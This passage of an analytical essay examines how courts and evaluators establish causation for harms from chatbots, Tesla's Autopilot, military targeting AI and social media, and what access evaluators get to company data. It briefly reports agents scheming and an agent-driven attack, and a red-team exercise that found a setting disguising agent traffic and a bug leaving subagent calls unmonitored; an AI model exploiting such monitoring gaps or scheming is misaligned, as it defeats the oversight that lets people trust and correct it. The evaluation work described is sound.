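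An injured person cannot prove the cause from the number of deaths among users. The complaint quotes an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that about 1,500 people a week who died by suicide had probably talked about it with ChatGPT. Altman got this figure by assuming that about a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT. If a tenth of all people use a product, we would expect about a tenth of suicides to be among its users even if it had no effect on anyone.

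The referrals to help also do not rule out causation. They suggest that ChatGPT may prevent some deaths, and if it does, the formula gives only a minimum for the probability that it caused one. A single harmful reply at a vulnerable moment could also be a but-for cause of a death, even after 100 good replies.

The same conversations can raise more than one causal question. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT. A suit in state court is about whether the chatbot contributed to the killing, and one in federal court is about whether it contributed to the suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). A jury could reasonably find that it contributed to one death but not the other.

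In some deaths, fewer steps separate the chatbot's words from the injury. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Medical experts can say whether the schedule was dangerous and whether her death is consistent with following it. Her parents would still have to show that she followed it and would not otherwise have stopped the medication. Her pharmacy records and remaining pills might help.

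### The Tesla data that a specialist recovered

Benavides v. Tesla shows what a machine's own records can add to an injured person's evidence. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

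For years Tesla said it did not have a key set of data from the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a specialist working for the plaintiffs had recovered the data from the car's computer. The data showed that the car had sent a record to Tesla shortly after the collision, and the company then found a copy on its servers. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. With it, the plaintiffs' experts could reconstruct what the car had detected and what Autopilot had done.

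In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million before the trial, and that many similar cases had been dismissed or settled.

The 33 percent is Tesla's share of responsibility, not the probability that it caused the crash. The crash might not have happened if McGee had watched the road, or if the car had prevented Autopilot from running there, so his conduct and the car's design could both be but-for causes.

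Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. In its motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause, and that he knew the car could not drive itself and would not stop for a stop sign. It also argued that the judge should not have admitted the evidence about how it handled the data. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

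That ruling left the data evidence in the case but did not create a rule that missing data proves a defect. The jury decided who was responsible and what they should pay, and we can't tell how much the missing data influenced its verdict. An appeal is under way. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the award or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech, 2026).

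Even complete data could not prove what McGee would have done in a differently designed car. But he survived and could testify about what he knew and expected, which the user in a chatbot suicide case cannot do.

### Recorders and crash reports

Most new cars have event data recorders, which save speed, braking and other measurements from the seconds around a crash. The EU requires recorders in new cars, and US rules specify what a recorder must capture if the manufacturer installs one. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has also required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems.

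In the Benavides trial, the plaintiffs used reports of other crashes. Tesla had admitted knowing of eight earlier crashes in which an inattentive driver had the car's automatic steering on, and the judge also allowed evidence of crashes from an NHTSA report. But she told the jurors they could use the earlier crashes only as evidence of what Tesla knew, not to infer that a defect had caused them. Tesla still objected that the plaintiffs had not shown the crashes to be similar enough.

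Chatbots have no equivalent of this system. A conversation log is in some ways more informative than a crash recorder, because it can contain every word the user and the product exchanged. But the company decides how long to keep it, and the family may not know it exists. The law generally doesn't require a chatbot company to tell a US regulator each time a user's death appears connected with its product, so a family's lawyers can't look up the number of similar deaths, as a crash victim's lawyers sometimes can.

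### The school in Minab

The families of children killed in Minab, Iran, have much less evidence. A strike hit a school there during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, killing about 120 children. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help select targets, had helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Accounts of the cause differ. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

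Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Even with access to Claude's weights, an outside evaluator would therefore first need the military's records to find out whether Claude was used for this target.

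Those records would have to show who or what proposed the school as a target, which images and databases the system used, and what the people approving the strike saw. If the location data were years out of date, an evaluator could rerun the system with current data and see whether it still proposed the school. To assess the effect of relying on AI, the evaluator would also need to know whether analysts working without the system would have checked the site. They might have taken longer but made the same mistake, using the same outdated data.

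The families probably can't obtain any of this through a US court. US law bars most claims against the government over wartime combat, and the government can withhold military secrets even in cases that proceed.

### What the EU's new product liability rules change

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to prove a claim when the manufacturer has the evidence. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. If a state is late, claimants generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

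The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive provides help in several steps:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets.
3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
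4. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
5. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, especially because of technical complexity, the court presumes whichever is in doubt, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's introductory text lists explaining an AI system's inner workings as an example of excessive difficulty, so a claimant might not need an expert to carry out activation patching.

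If a company withholds evidence, the court therefore presumes that its product was defective, but doesn't automatically presume that the defect caused the harm. Suppose a European family sues over a death like Adam's and the company refuses to hand over its safety alerts. The court would presume that the chatbot was defective. The family would still have to persuade the court that suicide is a typical result of such a defect, or that a causal link is likely and too difficult to prove.

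The directive covers death and medically recognised psychological harm, but courts may disagree about whether it covers bad advice. Its introductory text says that information is not a product. In Krone, a 2021 case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had left grated horseradish on her skin for hours because the article said hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could argue that its chatbot's answers are like that article. A claimant could reply that the software generated the answer, and that the defect was in the software.

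The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Discovery in the United States

The US has no general rule like the EU's for technically complex products, but American claimants can often demand more evidence. In discovery, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. News publishers used discovery to obtain 20 million ChatGPT conversations in their copyright suit. However, discovery is expensive, and a case may settle before the claimant gets much evidence.

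Judges can punish a company that refuses to cooperate. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* describes a request for a penalty that would end the case, made by the family of a 19-year-old who died in a crash. The family alleges that Tesla repeatedly withheld records of tests on the underside of its cars. If a company has lost electronic records it should have kept, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume the records were unfavourable to the company, but only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anyone expected a lawsuit usually carries no penalty.

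American law also has some presumptions. Florida lets jurors infer that a product was defective if it malfunctioned during normal use. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, August 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded. But courts limit such inferences. Another Florida panel ordered a new trial over a motorcycle accident because jurors had wrongly been told they could infer the driver's negligence unless he proved otherwise (Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash*).

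A chatbot's harmful reply is harder to recognize as a malfunction than an exploding car, because the software may have worked as its developer intended. The dispute may then be about whether the design was reasonable.

### When should a court presume the cause?

The best argument for presuming causation is that the company can often disprove it easily. OpenAI can rerun a conversation on the right version of its model, while a family can't. The presumption also gives the company a reason to keep good records.

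The main risk is that courts will blame products for harms they did not cause. The EU's Court of Justice faced this risk in 2017, when it considered a claim that a hepatitis B vaccine had caused a man's multiple sclerosis, although medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. It held that national courts could rely on serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the short time between the vaccination and the first symptoms, but could not automatically presume a cause when certain facts were present. Timing can mislead in chatbot cases too, as Adam's rising use shows.

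A presumption of causation leads to more correct findings if the company can disprove enough of the mistaken claims. Suppose 100 families bring plausible claims, and the chatbot was a but-for cause in 40 of them. If no family can prove its case and the court presumes nothing, 40 families wrongly lose. If the court presumes causation in every case, the other 60 families wrongly win unless the company can rebut their claims. If the company's records disprove 45 of those claims, 15 wrong findings remain. But if the records disprove none, because the dispute is about what the dead person would have done without the chatbot, the presumption leads to 60 wrong findings instead of 40.

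This suggests that courts should presume the facts that a company's records could disprove, such as which version was running, whether a filter failed, and whether an earlier version would have given the same reply. The same reasoning does not extend to whether a different reply would have saved someone's life, because the company has no special knowledge of that, and the family and doctors may know more. The directive does not make this distinction, but courts could do so when they decide whether a causal link is likely.

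The meaning of "likely" will also vary between countries. A German court normally has to be convinced of a fact, so a presumption based on likelihood could help a claimant considerably. An Irish court already asks only whether something is more likely than not, so the same rule might change little.

Another gap in the directive is that a company has to disclose only the evidence it has. If it deletes conversations after 30 days and a poisoning comes to light after three months, it no longer has the conversation to disclose, so the presumption of defect for non-disclosure would probably not apply. The claimant would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty and find some other way to show that a defect and a causal link were likely. Legislators could close this gap by requiring companies to keep certain records for a minimum period and applying the presumption when they do not.

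## Can evaluators rely on access that the company controls?

Requiring a company to keep records helps evaluators only if the company hands over complete ones. Social media researchers have depended on companies' data for longer than AI evaluators have. They have received faulty data, lost tools they relied on, and had their accounts disabled for collecting data themselves.

### Three disputes over Facebook's data

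In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data through Social Science One, a body that academics set up so that outsiders could study the platform's effects on elections. The main dataset counted how often people had viewed, clicked on and shared tens of millions of links. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had just published. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its US users, who had not engaged enough with political pages for the company to infer their politics.

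Suppose a false story reached 20 percent of the politically engaged half and 4 percent of the other half. Its true reach would be 12 percent, but the dataset would show 20 percent, and any estimate of the votes it changed would start from the wrong number. Researchers could not have found the mistake from the dataset alone. Giglietto needed a second source, which Facebook also controlled.

The Ad Observatory at New York University collected its own data through thousands of volunteers, who installed a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its ad library data. The company said that the project endangered users' privacy and that an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, required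 it to act. The FTC replied that the order did not require this. The dispute put at risk one of the few independent sources of data on ad targeting, which researchers need to separate the effects of advertisers' choices from those of Facebook's software.

The third dispute was over CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how people were reacting to public posts. Journalists and academics used it to follow false stories as they spread. Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, has some data that CrowdTangle lacked, but researchers have to apply for access, and most commercial news organizations do not qualify. To work out where a harm began, an investigator needs to know which account posted a story first and how quickly others picked it up. CrowdTangle could show this, though it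 could not show what a post did to its readers.

### Meta's 2020 election experiments

Meta has also given academics far more access than any of these tools offered. For the 2020 US election, it let 17 outside academics work with its own researchers to design experiments on its users. Meta did not pay the academics. They published their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' content, but only Meta's staff could work with the raw data.

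In 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported the main experiment on feeds, which covered 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. From late September to late December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw posts in reverse chronological order, while the others kept the usual ranked feed. The researchers surveyed both groups and tracked what they saw and did.

The chronological feed greatly changed people's experience. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time on Facebook than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. The chronological feed contained more political posts, more posts from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. Yet after three months the two groups did not differ significantly in political polarization, political knowledge or the other main attitudes the researchers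 measured.

A second experiment by Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events, but their attitudes did not change detectably. In another experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed 23,377 users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources, which also had no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

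These large randomized experiments are strong by the usual standards, but they measure only what happens when one person's feed changes and everyone else's stays the same. If Meta abolished ranking for all its users, publishers might write different headlines and politicians different posts, and no experiment on individuals would capture that. Three months may also be too short to undo years of exposure. The later browser-extension experiment on X did change people's feelings toward the other party, perhaps because it moved only hostile posts.

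Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. The academics could ask only about data they knew Meta had, and they depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed.

### The emergency changes to the feed

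Around the election, Meta made a series of temporary emergency changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that the experiment was running at the time, so the participants with the "usual" feed were seeing one that included these changes. Using data on how often people saw links from different news sources, they found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell while the changes were in force. The paper by Guess and colleagues had not accounted for the changes.

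Suppose, for illustration, that untrustworthy sources normally supply 5 percent of the news in ranked feeds and 4 percent in chronological ones, and that the emergency measures cut the ranked figure to 3 percent. An experiment during the emergency would find that ranking reduces the share of news from untrustworthy sources, although it increases that share in an ordinary month.

Guess and colleagues stood by their results and replied that their paper had already warned that another period or version of the algorithm might give different findings. That is a fair defence of the experiment, which correctly compared two feeds that existed in autumn 2020, but a weaker defence of the conclusion many readers drew, that Facebook's ranking in general reduces exposure to misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues' evidence has a weakness too, because it compares views before and after the changes, and what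 people posted also changed after the election.

Their criticism applies mainly to the findings about misinformation. The result on polarization could also depend on the emergency measures, but nobody has shown that it does. Meta could probably settle much of the dispute by publishing a dated list of every change it made to the ranking during the study, with its own test results for each. Outside researchers can't compile that list, and they can't ask for records of a change they don't know about.

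### What researchers can demand under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Under the first, researchers can get data that anyone could see on the site, such as public posts and their view counts. Researchers at nonprofit organizations qualify as well as those at universities, but all of them must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data.

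The second part covers internal data and has been open to applicants since 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organization and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for many platforms is Ireland. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

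Under the Commission's detailed rules, researchers may request, for example, records of what individual users saw, data used to personalize recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a feature. Researchers could use those results to answer many of the causal questions that outsiders have had to study with bots and browser extensions. If the platform had kept a holdout group like Twitter's, a researcher could request the group's data.

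The right still covers only research on "systemic risks", such as risks to elections, public health or children, and on what platforms do about them. A family could not use it to find out what a feed had shown their daughter. Researchers can request existing data but can't make a platform run a new experiment. A chatbot comes under the Act only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine.

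Companies have resisted even the easier part of Article 40, which covers access to public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, for three violations. For one of these, it found that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves and that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X has challenged the fine in the EU's General Court.

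Researchers have also gone to national courts. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit group, public data about the upcoming German election. The group did not get the data before the election, and the court later dismissed the case because it was no longer urgent. In February 2026 a Berlin appeals court ordered X to give the same group public data about Hungary's upcoming election. These orders matter for causal research because some data are useful only while events are unfolding. A researcher who learns about a coordinated campaign a year later can't survey the people who saw it about what they believed at the time.

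### Outside access to AI models

EU law gives researchers no equivalent right to study AI models. The nearest thing is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily and can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that an appendix to the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Companies are exempt if, for instance, they search for such evaluators and can't find any, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

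The Code also asks companies to give some outside evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. Like the access levels proposed for tests before release, this access does not include the logs that someone investigating a death would need.

The Commission has stronger powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a model's provider. If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act lets it request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Providers that refuse risk fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So the law allows compelled access to a model's internals,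 but only the Commission can start the process, and it has no duty to do so when an injured person asks.

Some American states have begun to require outside checks as well. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with requirements such as following their own published safety frameworks. A company could pass that audit and still have caused the harm someone else is investigating.

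### The promise of employee-like access

The largest offer of access so far came from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

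Amodei compared the idea to the supervisors that some banking regulators station inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies. METR had disclosed these ties, and an accountant with similar ones would probably have to decline the job.

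The objection is right that METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, but an evaluator without that authority can still establish facts as long as it sees the relevant evidence and can publish what it finds. Most of the debate since September has been about those two conditions.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared six days after Altman's promise. It asks companies to:

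- choose evaluators with no ownership ties or significant other business with them, whose pay does not depend on the findings
- embed several organizations with different expertise
- let evaluators publish their findings and evidence, with only narrow, time-limited redactions, and speak directly to the board
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
- give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable work

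The letter covers incidents of real-world harm as well as tests of capabilities, which makes it more relevant to causal questions than most proposals.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, propose a more detailed design. The company would grant any further access evaluators request unless it gives a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board, and eventually to a government body.

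They argue that arrangements made in advance would speed up investigations after an incident. This seems right, because the team investigating the Hugging Face attack spent much of its six days finding out how incomplete its records were. Evaluators already inside a company would know which logs exist and could ask staff to preserve them the same day.

Embedded evaluators can also find gaps in the records before anyone gets hurt. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing one setting disguised where an agent's traffic came from, and that a bug had left some subordinate agents' calls unmonitored. If such an agent had caused harm, its actions might not have been noticed until the evidence was gone.

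Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organizing the work around the company's own safety claims, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify each one. A claim such as "training did not reward deception" can be wrong in specific ways, so the company has less room to show evaluators only its best work. But this approach could miss harms about which the company has made no claim, such as agents organizing through a software store, which nobody at OpenAI would have thought to rule out.

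Apollo Research also wants access to models during training. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues add that signs of scheming can increase during training and then no longer be visible in the released model.

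### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Some of the terms of the assessments appear in the assessors' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

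| Assessor | Task | Selected terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; access to selected models, saved training stages and training records |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; can sample saved stages, training transcripts and monitoring records |
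| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results about models OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's assignment looks the most useful for causal questions. METR could use the saved stages and transcripts to find when a behaviour appeared, but the published terms do not mention the retraining that would confirm its cause.

Critics think the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She pointed out that evaluators learn from interviews what they are missing. If an employee who is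 not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and says OpenAI acted voluntarily, but finds it a bad sign that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise.

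By early December, the scope was also in dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result.

The rules on publication could matter more for attribution than the limits on access. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a team switched off a filter the week before someone was harmed. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the change log is outside the agreed access, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce's terms would have prevented it from publishing any result about the main model in the Hugging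 Face attack, because OpenAI had not released that model. OpenAI's board safety committee would receive the full version.

Some restrictions are reasonable. An engineer's memory can be wrong, so a company should have a chance to correct factual mistakes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, which makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit. But a fix can destroy evidence, so evaluators should be able to have the faulty version saved before anyone repairs it.

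The assessors did get the right to describe the conditions they worked under, and Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI approved and which it refused. If OpenAI refused access to the training data, for example, readers will know not to treat a finding of "no cause in training" as proof that training played no part.

### What Anthropic's private report changed

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

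METR conducted its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report under an earlier, more limited arrangement that would have let Anthropic veto the whole review. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed no conclusions. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

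They had read the internal version of the report, which contains examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That affects how much anyone should infer from a lack of reported incidents. If three serious incidents had happened and the monitors had a 90 percent chance of catching each, they would miss all three only once in 1,000 times. If the chance were 30 percent, they would miss all three about a third of the time. (The figures are invented, and assume that the monitors catch or miss each incident independently.)

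A later review found a similar difference between private and public versions. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

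Evaluators can also catch plain errors. In May, METR (2026) reported that an earlier Anthropic risk report had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary of a staff survey. METR accepted the risk report's conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence Anthropic presented.

In these cases, private access made METR's judgement better informed, but the public could not check it. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic withheld the details to avoid helping its competitors, which is a legitimate reason. But readers have to trust METR's choice between interpretations they can't see, and that would not satisfy a court.

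### Voluntary or compelled access

The best argument for voluntary access is that it has produced most of the deep evidence so far. No law required the companies to let the academics run their experiments on Facebook or let METR read agents' raw reasoning at OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. A company that cooperates can explain what its records mean and rerun a model, while one acting under a court order may hand over millions of files without explaining them.

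A company can choose when to cooperate, and this can distort what the public learns even if every study is honest. Suppose 30 of 100 products cause some harm. If companies allow outsiders to study 60 of the harmless products and only 5 of the harmful ones, the studies will find harm in 5 of 65 cases, or about 8 percent, when the true figure is 30 percent. This can happen without any company lying, if companies are more reluctant to allow studies of the products that worry them.

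Voluntary access can also end when evaluators most need it. After an injury, the company expects a lawsuit, and its lawyers have good reason to refuse anything the law does not require. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack but set the dates and subjects they could cover, and a bereaved family could not count on getting even that much access.

Compelled access has different weaknesses. It is slow, as the German election case shows, and the person asking has to know what to ask for. A reluctant company may provide only the minimum, and the data may be as faulty as those Facebook shared voluntarily. Governments also differ in how much they can be trusted with sensitive conversations, and a regulator could misuse the power to demand them.

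Legal duties and voluntary cooperation work best for different evidence. A legal duty suits what evaluators need in nearly every investigation and a company can provide without much judgement: the conversation, the model version, the system prompt, a dated list of changes, and the ability to rerun the saved model. Deeper work, such as retraining a model or tracing its internal computation, depends on help from the company's engineers, and a court order can't make them want to find the answer. Companies might offer that help more readily if the law had already given evaluators the basic records and refusing no longer kept the incident quiet.

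However they get access, evaluators should check the data against a source the company does not control. For example, they could compare a platform's figures with records donated by users. This check is possible only if outsiders are allowed to collect data without the company's permission.

### Legal protection for independent researchers

Collecting data independently can get a researcher banned or sued. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts for reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. A small group without good lawyers might have withdrawn its report rather than fight the suit. AI companies' terms of service often forbid testing that makes a model misbehave, and an automated system may suspend an account before anyone asks what the tests were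 for.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for researchers who test AI systems. First, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith, follow rules for reporting the flaws they find, and avoid harming users. Second, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for good-faith testing. An independent body such as a university could vet applicants for this protection, so that the company could not favour its friends, and suspended researchers would get an explanation and a way to appeal. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

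A safe harbour would protect black-box tests and donated records, which a company can't select or redact, but it would not give evaluators any new data. It would also reduce the incentive to publish only flattering results, since researchers could no longer lose their accounts for publishing unflattering ones. The main objection is that people planning real attacks could claim to be researchers. To address this, Longpre and colleagues propose that companies remain free to act against anyone who breaks the rules, and that disputes be decided by what the person did with the flaw they found.

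Protections for outside AI researchers have been only partly adopted. In October 2024, US copyright officials declined to exempt AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks. They found that the obstacles researchers had described came mostly from account bans and terms of service, which an exemption would not remove. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne published a standard promise to protect good-faith AI research, which companies can choose to adopt. The EU Code of Practice goes further by having signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who are given access after release, as long as those evaluators follow certain rules. This promise covers only evaluators the company has already accepted, so a researcher who tests ChatGPT from an ordinary account after reading about a poisoning still depends mostly on the company's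 goodwill.
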